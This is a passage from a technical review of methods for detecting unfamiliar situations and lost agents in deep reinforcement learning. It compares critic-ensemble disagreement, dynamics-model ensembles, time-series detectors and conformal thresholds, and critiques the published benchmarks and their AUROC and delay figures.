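*Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same group (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues), changed the environment in steps. In the grid, each of seven test versions moved the range of starting positions one column to the right and the range of goals one column to the left. In LunarLander, where a simulated rocket has to land on a pad, five test versions moved the pad progressively further from its training positions. The detector labelled a sample unfamiliar if the variance of the ten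 outputs was more than one standard deviation above the average variance on familiar samples.

The researchers scored the detector by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar samples it catches). The best score was 0.903, for heads with priors in the most altered version of LunarLander. The ensembles' scores generally rose with the size of the change. Concrete dropout's scores were erratic and showed no clear relation to the size of the change, and doubling the number of runs per input from 40 to 80 improved them only slightly.

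An F1 of 0.903 is good but less impressive than an AUROC of 0.903, because a detector that flags every sample gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of the samples are unfamiliar. The threshold would also flag about 16 per cent of familiar samples if their uncertainties were normally distributed, which is too many for an alarm that runs at every step.

The low scores for small changes are partly due to the labels. The researchers labelled every sample from an altered version as unfamiliar, but the altered versions overlap with training. In the first altered grid, four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns also occurred in training, so about 64 per cent of the starting layouts could have appeared there. A perfect detector of unfamiliar states would not flag these layouts, and its score would be lower as a result.

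These experiments support disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity, at least for small networks in tasks without random outcomes. They are weaker evidence that disagreement signals failure. Sedlmeier and colleagues found that high ensemble uncertainty correlated strongly with low returns, but both changed as the environment moved away from training. Showing that disagreement identifies failures would require comparing successful and failed episodes within the same altered version of the environment.

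### Aborting an attempt

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used an ensemble of critics to interrupt an agent before it entered a state from which it might be unable to return to its starting state. Simulated robots learned two policies at once, a task policy and a reset policy that returned them to the starting state. Before a robot took an action from the task policy, the reset policy's critics estimated how well a reset would go afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the robot dropped the action and the reset policy took over.

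The researchers considered three ways to combine the critics. This is how the rules would treat the five divergent outputs from the earlier example, with a threshold of 4:

| Rule | Condition for an abort | Outputs 8.1, 3.0, 6.5, 1.2, 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Any critic is below the threshold | Abort (lowest is 1.2) |
| Realist | The mean is below the threshold | Continue (mean is 5.2) |
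| Optimistic | All critics are below the threshold | Continue (highest is 8.1) |

None of these rules measures disagreement directly. If all five critics output 3.0, every rule aborts even though the critics agree. But the pessimistic rule responds to the spread, because the lowest output falls as the outputs spread out. If the outputs of 20 critics, the number used in most of the experiments, are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean.

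The aborts reduced the number of manual resets. In a task where a robot arm pushed a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many resets. In another task, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many. With a single critic instead of an ensemble, the arm failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets. Expanding a small ensemble to up to 50 critics reduced the resets only slightly.

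However, the choice of rule made little difference in the robot tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit came from less biased predictions in new states, rather than from caution where critics differ. If so, these results support averaging several critics more than using their disagreement as a warning. The rule did matter in a small grid, where the pessimistic and realist rules stopped the agent from exploring when the threshold was high.

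The method is also limited to detecting states that are hard to reset, such as a puck outside the arm's reach or a robot at the bottom of a cliff. It would not detect a robot that wanders around on safe ground, because the robot can easily go back to the start and its reset critics would give high values.

### Disagreement about values or about what happens next

Critics can disagree because their training signal is noisy, even in familiar states. *Query the Agent* (Alverio, Katz and Barbu, 2022) avoided some of this noise by comparing predictions of the next state instead of value estimates. Its agent learned to reach goals in two-dimensional mazes and chose practice goals in places where it was most uncertain. Each of the agent's three critics had an extra output layer that predicted the next state from the same internal representation the critic used to estimate value. The standard deviation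 of the three predictions measured the agent's uncertainty.

When the researchers used the spread of the Q-values instead, the agent did much worse. They attribute this to the Q-value's target, which includes an uncertain estimate of later value, whereas the agent observes the next state. Using the next state makes the method similar to an ensemble of dynamics models, which predict how the environment responds.

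The comparison is informative, but it measured how fast the agent learned, and the selection of goals demanded unusual precision. The method rescaled the uncertainties to run from 0 to 1 and gave each candidate goal $k$ a weight of

$$\max(626\,\epsilon_k - 591,\; 0),$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the rescaled uncertainty. The weight is zero unless $\epsilon_k$ exceeds 0.944, so the agent only ever practised on goals within the top 6 per cent of the scale. This would explain why even small amounts of artificial noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05, hurt learning badly. An alarm only has to separate familiar states from clearly unfamiliar ones, and noisy Q-values might still be good enough for that.

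Alverio and colleagues also object to ensembles separate from the agent, because such ensembles measure the uncertainty of other networks. This objection matters for PPO agents because they normally have only one critic. An evaluator could record such an agent's episodes and train five new critics on them. Disagreement among the new critics could show that a situation was rare in the recordings, but not that the agent's own network had processed it incorrectly.

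### Critic disparity before deployment

An ensemble can also help decide whether a policy is ready for use. Robots often train in simulation with *domain randomization*, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction so that the policy can cope with the real world. It is hard to know how much variation is enough without trying the policy on the robot. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use the disagreement among several critics, which they call critic disparity, to judge whether the policy is ready.

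Their method starts with a small set of recordings from the target environment, made with a different policy known to be safe. After each round of training in simulation, the critics evaluate these recordings. If the variance among the critics' estimates is above a threshold, the method widens the range of simulated conditions and trains again. Otherwise, the newly trained policy may run on the robot.

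Ordinary critics might not disagree enough for this to work, so the method trains them to respond differently to unfamiliar conditions. On data from the normal simulation, each critic learns in the usual way. On data from a more strongly randomized simulation, the training loss includes a penalty of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_i^2}{2 w^2}\right), \qquad w = 0.01,$$

where $\delta_i$ is critic $i$'s TD error. The penalty is 1 if the critic matches its own target exactly and only about 0.01 if it misses by 0.03. The formula never compares the critics with each other. It pushes each one away from its own target, and critics with different initial weights will presumably miss in different ways. The method adjusts the weight of the penalty to keep it at about 10 per cent of the total loss.

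Danesh and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose mass they increased. At all three stages of training, which covered progressively wider ranges of mass, their critics had higher variance at unfamiliar masses than at familiar ones. Other methods separated the two only at some stages or not at all. The test favours their critics somewhat, because the extra training data also varied the mass. It does not show how the critics would respond to other kinds of change, such as a broken joint.

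In the same simulation, lower variance on the target recordings went with higher returns in the target environment. But the comparison covered three stages of each agent's training, during which the variance fell and the returns rose. Anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with the returns.

The researchers also used the method on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. A policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body failed the check. After they widened the range to 3 kg and trained it further, the policy passed. It then walked on three kinds of floor with a 3 kg payload, without any failures. These trials show that the check accepted a sound policy, but establishing that the earlier rejection was necessary would require running the rejected policy.

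Unlike an alarm during an episode, this check uses recordings from another policy, so it tests whether the target environment resembles the critics' training data. The new policy may visit states that the recordings do not contain, and may lose direction there.

### Training towards and against disagreement

Some agents use disagreement during training, which could change what it means afterwards. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, train agents to seek it out. The agent must reach a distant target $g^*$ and gets no useful reward until it arrives, so it practises on easier goals. It picks them from the places it has already reached, using six critics. In the version used for the experiments, the score of a goal $g$ comes down to

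$$\alpha\,\bar V(s_0, g) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar V(g, g^*) + \sigma(s_0, g),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The first term is high for goals that the agent can reach, the next for goals that are close to the target, and the last for goals about which the critics disagree.

In maps of a maze, the critics' disagreement was largest at the edge of the area the agent could reach, but it did not indicate which part of that edge to explore. In artificial mazes with up to six dimensions, the full method reached the target, while a version without the middle term consistently failed in more than three dimensions. The average values gave the agent its direction, and the disagreement only marked where its experience ended.

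An agent that seeks out states where its critics disagree gathers data in those states, and the critics then come to agree because they have been trained on more data. This should not make disagreement a less reliable warning sign. Penalizing disagreement during training is more worrying.

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, lower the training target where critics disagree. Their purpose is to stop agents from overrating actions they know little about. All critics learn from the same target,

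$$y = r + \gamma\,\big(Q_{\min} - \alpha\,\sigma_Q\big),$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest of the critics' estimates for the next state and action, and $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this improved the average scores of two standard methods, TD3 and SAC, by 18.5 and 18.8 per cent over six simulated robot tasks.

For the same five outputs (8.1, 3.0, 6.5, 1.2 and 7.2), with no reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the preceding state is 0.99 × (1.2 − 0.2 × 2.64), or about 0.66. All five critics train on this target. If training succeeds, their estimates for that state will be close together and low. The warning is then in the low level of the estimates, and an operator who watches only the spread will miss it.

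To some extent, this already happens in ordinary TD3 and SAC agents, which commonly use the lower of two critics' estimates as the target. For two critics, the lower estimate equals the mean minus one standard deviation:

$$\min(Q_1, Q_2) = \bar Q - \sigma_Q.$$

Soffair and Katz's penalty therefore strengthens a pressure that many agents train under anyway.

This doesn't show what happens in states that never occur in training, where no target pushes the critics to agree. An agent that avoids uncertain actions also learns less about them, so its critics might keep disagreeing there. The experiments by Danesh and colleagues hint at the opposite. Two of the methods they tested, PBRL and RORL, penalize unfamiliar actions during training, and the critics of both failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar masses. But these methods differ from the others in several ways, and a standard method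 without the diversity penalty also did worse than the version with it. A proper test would train the same agent with and without the disagreement penalty, then compare how well the spread detects the same unfamiliar levels. Soffair and Katz designed their method to improve training, so their scores do not show how the penalty affects detection.

### Keeping the critics diverse, and the cost

Critics in an ensemble can become similar even without a penalty if they train for a long time on the same data and towards the same targets. In the tests with the four-legged robot, EDAC, a method that deliberately diversifies its critics, did well at separating familiar from unfamiliar masses after one round of further training but rarely separated them after the next. An alarm that worked when the operator set its threshold may therefore stop working after an update to the agent.

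A simple precaution is to keep a fixed set of strange inputs, such as mirrored or scrambled images, and measure the spread of the critics' estimates on them after every update. The spread should shrink on familiar inputs as training continues. If it shrinks just as much on the strange ones, the critics have probably become too similar.

Sharing layers saves computation but limits how much the critics can differ. In the grid used by Sedlmeier and colleagues, the shared layers have about 13,400 weights, and each head adds only 260 if it has one output per move. A network with ten heads is therefore about 17 per cent larger than a network with one, while ten separate networks would be ten times as large. But all ten heads use the same features. If those features leave out the coin or a buzzsaw, no head's output can depend on it, and the heads may agree only because of this omission.

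If the critics are small, even separate networks don't need too much compute, and an evaluator can run them on recordings after the episode. Compute becomes a problem when each critic is a large model. Diaz-Bone and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and say the method may be impractical for language models.

### Agreement on the wrong goal

Even separate and well-trained critics can share a mistake. Write each critic's output as

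$$V_i(s) = V^{\text{true}}(s) + b(s) + e_i(s),$$

where $b$ is an error common to all critics and $e_i$ is the part specific to critic $i$. Subtracting the mean removes both the true value and the common error, so the variance measures only the differences between the $e_i$. The common error can be as large as it likes.

In CoinRun, five critics might all learn to rely on the end wall instead of the coin. If the agent runs past the coin in a test level, they might then output 9.8, 9.9, 9.7, 9.8 and 9.8 at the bare wall. The standard deviation is only 0.06, but the correct value is 0. Low disagreement therefore does not show that the agent is heading for the right goal.

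The usual sources of variation do little to prevent this. Training critics on different samples of the levels doesn't help, because the coin is next to the wall in all of them. Different initial weights help only if they lead some critics to rely on the coin, and if the wall is easier to learn, most or all critics may rely on the wall. Randomized priors create disagreement about images that look unlike the training images, but an image of the wall without a coin looks much like one with a coin, so each head will still mostly cancel its fixed random network.

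The same problem limits a theoretical argument by Danesh and colleagues. They derive a lower bound on how much the correct values change when the environment's physics differ from those in training, and conclude that the variance among the critics will reliably reveal the change. This assumes that the critics will disagree under the new physics. But critics that have seen only the old physics may all continue to predict the old values, in which case they are all wrong by a similar amount and their variance stays low. The diversity penalty that Danesh and colleagues use can make the critics disagree, but only for changes similar to those in the randomized data.

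A more general reply to the objection is to look deliberately for models that fit the training data equally well but differ on new cases. Suppose the designer has some images from the new levels but no rewards for them. Two reward models can then train together. Both must predict the known rewards, and the training procedure penalizes them for giving the same answers on the new images. One model might end up rewarding the coin and the other the wall:

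| Image | Model that rewards the coin | Model that rewards the wall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin next to the wall (training) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin without the wall | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wall without the coin | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The designer can now see the ambiguity that ordinary critics hid. They can ask a person which model is right, or have the agent satisfy both, for instance by collecting the coin and then running to the wall.

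The ACE agent (short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation") applies this idea to CoinRun. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2023 that it overcame the misplaced-coin problem without any new reward information from the changed levels. This is evidence that the training data can support the right goal even when an ordinary agent learns the wrong one. The researchers judged success by whether the agent pursued the coin, so they did not test disagreement as an alarm that lets an observer tell a lost agent from a misdirected one.

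Another difficulty with the approach is that countless models fit the training data but differ elsewhere, mostly in irrelevant ways. For example, two models might disagree about the colour of the background but agree about the wall. The new images therefore have to include cases that distinguish between the goals that matter, and someone has to recognize those cases. If the penalty is too strong, the models will disagree about everything new, and the alarm will go off in every unfamiliar level.

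### Unfamiliar does not mean lost

Suppose the critics are diverse and share no large error. Their disagreement then measures how little their training says about the value of the present state. Whether the agent has lost direction is a separate matter, and all four combinations can occur:

| | The agent pursues a goal | The agent has lost direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar states, low disagreement** | It runs to the coin in an ordinary level | It paces between two platforms of a kind it often saw in training |
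| **Unfamiliar states, high disagreement** | It jumps skilfully past obstacles in colours it has never seen | It stands still in front of an obstacle of an unknown kind |

Agents get lost in familiar states when those states occur in an unusual sequence. The Breakout agent that kept bouncing its ball through empty space, for instance, may have seen thousands of similar images in training. Critics without memory should disagree no more on the hundredth bounce than on the first.

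Critics also commonly disagree in situations the agent can handle. Many of the humanoid robots that took over from another agent in mid-stride recovered from unfamiliar postures and kept walking. Skills can carry over to a new situation even when the critics can't reliably predict the reward there. The policy only needs to rank the actions correctly, which is often easier than predicting the return. Several policies might therefore choose the same action even where several critics disagree about the outcome.

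A detector of unfamiliarity can still look like a good detector of lost agents. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 episodes, the agent gets lost in 40 of the 200 episodes in unfamiliar levels and 10 of the 800 in familiar levels. A detector that gives every episode in an unfamiliar level a score of 1 and every other episode a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.82 for lost agents, counting ties as half, although it uses no information about what the agent did. Among the 200 unfamiliar episodes alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

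To test whether critic disagreement detects loss of direction, an evaluator should therefore compare lost and purposeful agents in equally unfamiliar levels. It would also help to track the spread of the critics' estimates through each episode. If the spread is already high in the first frame, it reflects the level. If it starts low and rises as the agent strays from its usual path, it may reflect a change in the agent, although a purposeful agent entering a new part of the level would produce the same rise.

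## Detecting unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

Disagreement between critics indirectly measures how unfamiliar a situation is, because critics can disagree only about value. Dedicated detectors, most of which don't need a critic, compare the agent's observations, and sometimes its actions, with recordings from the normal environment.

### Unfamiliar states, corrupted observations and altered transitions

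In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. It observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole. At least three kinds of shift can occur:

| Kind of shift | Example in CartPole | What a recording shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | The episode starts with the pole leaning further than it ever did in training | Unusual values that still follow from one another in the normal way |
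| Corrupted observation | The angle sensor reads five degrees too high | Readings that may not fit together, although the cart and pole behave normally |
| Altered transition | The pole is four times as long | States that may all look ordinary, but actions with unusual effects |

Terms for corrupted observations and altered transitions vary between papers. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call the first *sensory anomalies* and the second *semantic anomalies*. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, count only severe changes to the transitions as out-of-distribution and treat sensor noise as a separate problem. Two papers on out-of-distribution detection may therefore have tested different things.

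One kind of shift often leads to another because the agent's actions affect what it observes next. If the pole is longer, the policy's usual pushes have different effects and may carry the cart into states it never reached in training. A wrong angle reading can do the same by making the policy push at the wrong moment. By contrast, an image classifier's answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. A detector for an agent may therefore respond to the consequences of a fault rather than the fault itself.

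A fault can also be hard to detect because the policy corrects for it. In CartPole, Haider and colleagues' agent lost only 2 per cent of its reward under severe disturbances, such as a strong force on the pole. The cart mostly stayed in familiar states, and four detectors that scored each state by itself had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.49. A detector that also used the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.96.

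Methods designed for single images have a similar weakness. If a sensor lags by ten steps, each delayed reading could still have appeared in training. A detector can detect the delay only by comparing the reading with those around it or with the agent's recent actions.

### What the detectors compute

Most detectors use a model fitted to recordings of the trained agent in its normal environment. They give each new step a higher score the worse it fits this model.

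The simplest detectors measure how far a state lies from the recorded ones. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes into account how the parts of a state usually vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the state, $\mu$ the average recorded state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Suppose speed and tilt both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A state with both at 1 scores about 1. A state with speed at 1 and tilt at −1 scores 20, although neither value is unusual by itself. Density estimation is more flexible, because it scores a state by how few recorded states lie near it, but it becomes less reliable as the number of dimensions grows.

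An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it should reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a score of how unfamiliar an input is. Some autoencoders also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, so the detector misses them.

To detect altered transitions, Haider and colleagues predict what each action will do. Five networks receive the current state and action, and each outputs a mean and a variance for every part of the next state. The detector draws 200 guesses from each network and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows. The score is the error of the best guess:

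$$z_t = \min_i \big\| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1} \big\|^2.$$

A transition counts as normal if at least one network predicts it well, so ordinary chance events shouldn't trigger the detector if the networks learned to predict them. Haider and colleagues tested this *dynamics ensemble* on four simulated control tasks, with changes to body mass, external forces and several kinds of interference with the agent's actions. AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe disturbances but only 0.47 to 0.58 for minor ones. The minor disturbances, mostly changes of about 1 per cent, also hardly affected the reward.

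They also tried scoring the same predictions by their spread and ignoring the observed next state:

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the best guess | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Spread of the guesses | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes about disturbed transitions, so their predictions stay close together. Critics that share an error will also agree. A next-state prediction can be checked one step later, but a value estimate covers the rest of the episode, so it takes longer to check. The closest one-step check for a critic is the TD error, which uses the observed reward and next state. TD errors might therefore detect changed dynamics better than critic disagreement does, though this experiment included no critics.

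Some agents already contain a *world model*, which predicts how the environment will respond. The one in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* predicts a compressed version of the next observation, then updates that prediction when the real observation arrives. A large gap between the prediction and its updated version suggests that something is new. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) addresses this use of world models. The designer doesn't have to train a separate predictor, but if the world model keeps learning after deployment, the gap will shrink as it adapts, even if the agent copes no better.

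### Changes that build up over time

A detector that checks one transition at a time can miss a disturbance that is small at every step but persistent. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts every image in the same way. They trained agents with random noise that was independent from step to step. To imitate a persistent fault, they made the noise correlated over time, but no stronger, from a random moment in each test episode.

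The detector DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics for each number in the state over a window of the last ten steps, such as its median, its number of peaks and how strongly it correlates with itself a few steps earlier. An *isolation forest* then scores these statistics. It repeatedly splits the training data at random values, and an unusual window tends to end up alone after a few splits.

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with correlated sensor noise, while the dynamics ensemble averaged 0.59. But on the severe CartPole disturbances that Haider and colleagues used, the dynamics ensemble scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER only 0.55 to 0.71. A sudden push is visible in a single transition, whereas detecting a change in the noise pattern requires a longer window.

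A variant called DEXTER+C adds up the scores with the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) method:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A}\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the present score and $\bar{A}$ is its average in normal episodes. Adding up TD errors works the same way, except that the sum $S_t$ cannot fall below zero, so a long normal stretch cannot cancel out a later fault. The alarm threshold is set using whole normal episodes, to target false alarms in 1 per cent of them.

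Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window, and the other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

$$k = 1.5 \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1} (x_w - x_i)^2\right).$$

The windows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 2) have the same average, but with $\sigma^2 = 8$ their similarities are 1.5 and about 0.55. The average therefore captures a lasting offset, while the similarity captures a change in rhythm. Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE beat the dynamics ensemble in 11 of 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, but the ensemble did better on four of the five severe disturbances in Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task.

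### A guaranteed detection rate

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aim to detect both unfamiliar states and altered transitions. They train five *conditional variational autoencoders*, which compress and reconstruct the next state given the current state. Transitions that were common in training should have a low reconstruction error. In tests with randomly altered physics or actions, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across four tasks and was higher than that of the dynamics ensemble and DEXTER on every task.

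The guarantee comes from *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold by ranking scores from known examples. Prashant and colleagues rank the restoration errors for normal transitions and choose a tolerance $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 errors, the threshold is the 50th smallest. The detector flags a transition if all five networks have errors at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this rule catches at least 95 per cent of out-of-distribution transitions.

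However, the calibration data contain only normal transitions, so this guarantee also assumes that unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as normal ones. The threshold is also so low that a single network would flag about 95 per cent of normal transitions. If the five networks' errors were independent, requiring all five to exceed the threshold would reduce this to about 77 per cent, but the guaranteed detection rate would fall to about 77 per cent as well.

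Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate. A threshold near the top of the normal errors would be more practical for an alarm that runs at every step. It would limit false alarms without assuming what faults look like, but it couldn't guarantee a detection rate.

### Does uncertainty about value miss changed dynamics?

Prashant and colleagues also claim that methods based on value uncertainty cannot detect perturbed transitions. If this were true in general, critic disagreement would be useless for detecting changes in the environment's dynamics.

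They cite earlier work and give an argument that is sound for a single transition. Suppose something knocks a robot from one familiar posture into another that its action would not normally lead to. Both postures were common in training, so the critics agree before and after the knock. Their outputs depend only on the current observation and, for Q-values, the action. A model of the transitions would predict the jump poorly.

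A lasting change, by contrast, can carry the agent into states where the critics do disagree. In an early example, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered CartPole, a pendulum task and the video game Pong. They changed one physical property at a time in CartPole and the pendulum task, using values from a tenth to ten times normal in CartPole, and corrupted the images in Pong. They then tested detectors on the altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

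One of their detectors measured uncertainty about value as the standard deviation of Q-values across an ensemble. When the dynamics of CartPole were changed by making the pole four times its normal length, the detector distinguished the altered environment from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.993, and the standard deviation exceeded the alarm threshold from the first few steps. But this was the detector's best result among many altered versions, and its best AUROC in the pendulum task was only 0.619. Since the agent failed in all of the altered versions, the test also can't show whether a high standard deviation indicated failure or just a changed environment.

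Prashant and colleagues did not test their claim directly. They omitted the value-uncertainty detectors' results for randomly perturbed actions, saying that these methods are not designed for such changes. For altered physics, the two detectors scored between 0.38 and 0.75, and one slightly outperformed the new method in CartPole (0.750 to 0.737). Both detectors estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, which Sedlmeier and colleagues had found less reliable than using an ensemble. The claim is plausible for disturbances that are brief or that the policy corrects, but it is too strong for lasting changes.

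### Eight detectors and nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on the same set of faults. The agent had learned through Q-learning to land reliably in LunarLander, the rocket-landing task that Sedlmeier and colleagues also used. The agent observes eight numbers: position, speed, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground.

The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. They then tested each of the nine faults in 20 episodes, always starting at step 166. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault:

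| Fault | What happens | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Broken correlation | Some readings change places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | Density | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 |
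| Stuck actuator | The craft often repeats an old action | Density | 0.919 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger than normal | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements are larger only while the main engine fires | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow larger over 200 steps | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 |

Sensor faults are easy to detect if they produce implausible readings or sequences. Delayed readings remain plausible, and the best detector did only moderately well on them. Larger faults are also easier to detect. The dynamics ensemble had an AUROC of 0.61 when movements were 15 per cent larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 2.2 times the normal size.

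The stuck actuator shows that a detector can succeed without identifying the cause of a fault. The detectors received the action the policy had chosen, not the one the craft carried out. Density estimation worked best because the craft soon reached unusual states. The method would probably respond the same way to any other fault that led to such states.

Averaged over all nine faults, the detectors performed as follows:

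| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay in steps | False positives when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Density | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
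| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

*Lyapunov divergence* measures how quickly stretches of the path that start out similar move apart.

The ensemble disagreement in this table is between models that predict the next state, not between critics, so its score of 0.720 doesn't measure how well critic disagreement would have done. The score is consistent with Haider and colleagues' finding that the spread of next-state predictions is a weaker signal than the error of those predictions, which the dynamics ensemble uses.

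All of these figures come from one policy in one task, where the agent observes only eight numbers. The rankings might be very different for agents that see images.

### Comparing scores at the same time step

A detector's score may rise during a landing episode even without a fault, because the craft's situation changes as it descends to the ground. This complicates the most obvious way to evaluate a detector, which is to compare its scores before and after a fault begins.

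Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by taking normal episodes and labelling every step from 166 onwards as faulty. These episodes contain no real faults, so a sound comparison should give an AUROC of about 0.5. Ensemble disagreement and four other detectors, including the dynamics ensemble, scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and Lyapunov divergence reached 0.81.

Their solution is *matched-time* scoring, which compares each step after the onset of a fault with the same step of a normal episode that began from the same random seed. Suppose a detector outputs 0.2 early and 0.5 late in every episode, with or without a fault. Comparing late steps from faulty episodes with early normal steps gives an AUROC of 1, while comparing them with late normal steps gives 0.5. With matched-time scoring, the average AUROC for Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.90 to 0.54, so nearly all of its apparent success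 came from the passage of time. The average for the dynamics ensemble fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

If the fault affects the craft itself, the faulty and normal episodes diverge after step 166. The comparison then includes all the fault's consequences, such as an early crash or a long detour.

Earlier results may suffer from the same problem. Haider, Nasvytis, Aljaafari and their colleagues all started each disturbance at a random moment and continued it until the end of the episode. Late steps are then disturbed more often than early ones. If every starting moment is equally likely and the scores from all episodes go into one pool, a "detector" that outputs only the number of the current step has an AUROC of

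$$\int_0^1 2t\,(2t - t^2)\,dt = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end. The factor $2t$ describes how disturbed steps are distributed over the episode, and $2t - t^2$ is the share of undisturbed steps that come before $t$.

In Pusher, another task with a robot arm, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for nine of the ten disturbances and hardly differed between minor and severe ones. A score that rises with time could produce this pattern, but the published results don't show whether it did. Drift can also lower the AUROC. Haider and colleagues found AUROCs as low as 0.23 for minor disturbances, which they attribute to the robot briefly moving into a stable position at the start of an episode. This phase is rare in the recordings, so density-based detectors give it high scores.

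Value estimates and critic disagreement can drift too. Lost agents tend to have long episodes, so a signal that simply rises with time could appear to detect when an agent is lost.

### Detection delay

*Detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, an undetected fault counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time left in the episode, so the average delay reflects both late alarms and missed faults.

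The dynamics ensemble had the best AUROC but the longest average delay, at 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal recordings, and many faulty steps scored above normal ones but below that threshold. For scaled dynamics, the ensemble took 297 steps on average. The time-series detector took 27 steps, with an AUROC almost as high (0.90 to 0.93).

Nasvytis and colleagues' results also show that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. In Reacher, the dynamics ensemble had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe external force, but when combined with a cumulative sum and a threshold set on normal episodes, it almost never raised the alarm before the episode ended. In CartPole, the same combination took only one to three steps to detect any severe disturbance.

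A short delay can be equally misleading. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at a random 1 per cent of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps over the 334 steps after a fault begins. That is shorter than the average delay of seven of the eight detectors in the comparison. When observations were delayed, the time-series detector raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC was only 0.53, so many of those alarms would probably have gone off without the fault.

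Detection delays are comparable only between detectors with the same false-alarm rate, preferably counted per episode. If steps are independent, a rate of 1 per cent per step produces at least one false alarm in about 97 per cent of normal 334-step episodes.

### A detected shift and a lost agent

In all of these experiments, a step counts as positive if the researchers had changed something, whatever the agent did next. In CartPole, the dynamics ensemble detected severe disturbances almost perfectly, but the agent kept the pole balanced and lost 2 per cent of its reward. Stopping the agent at each alarm would have interrupted mostly successful episodes.

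For the five sensor faults in *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues corrupted the readings after recording normal flights, so the faults could not affect how the agent flew. An AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise shows that the detector recognizes corrupted readings, but no agent in these flights had lost direction. Sensor noise during a flight might make the agent lose direction, or the agent might land anyway.

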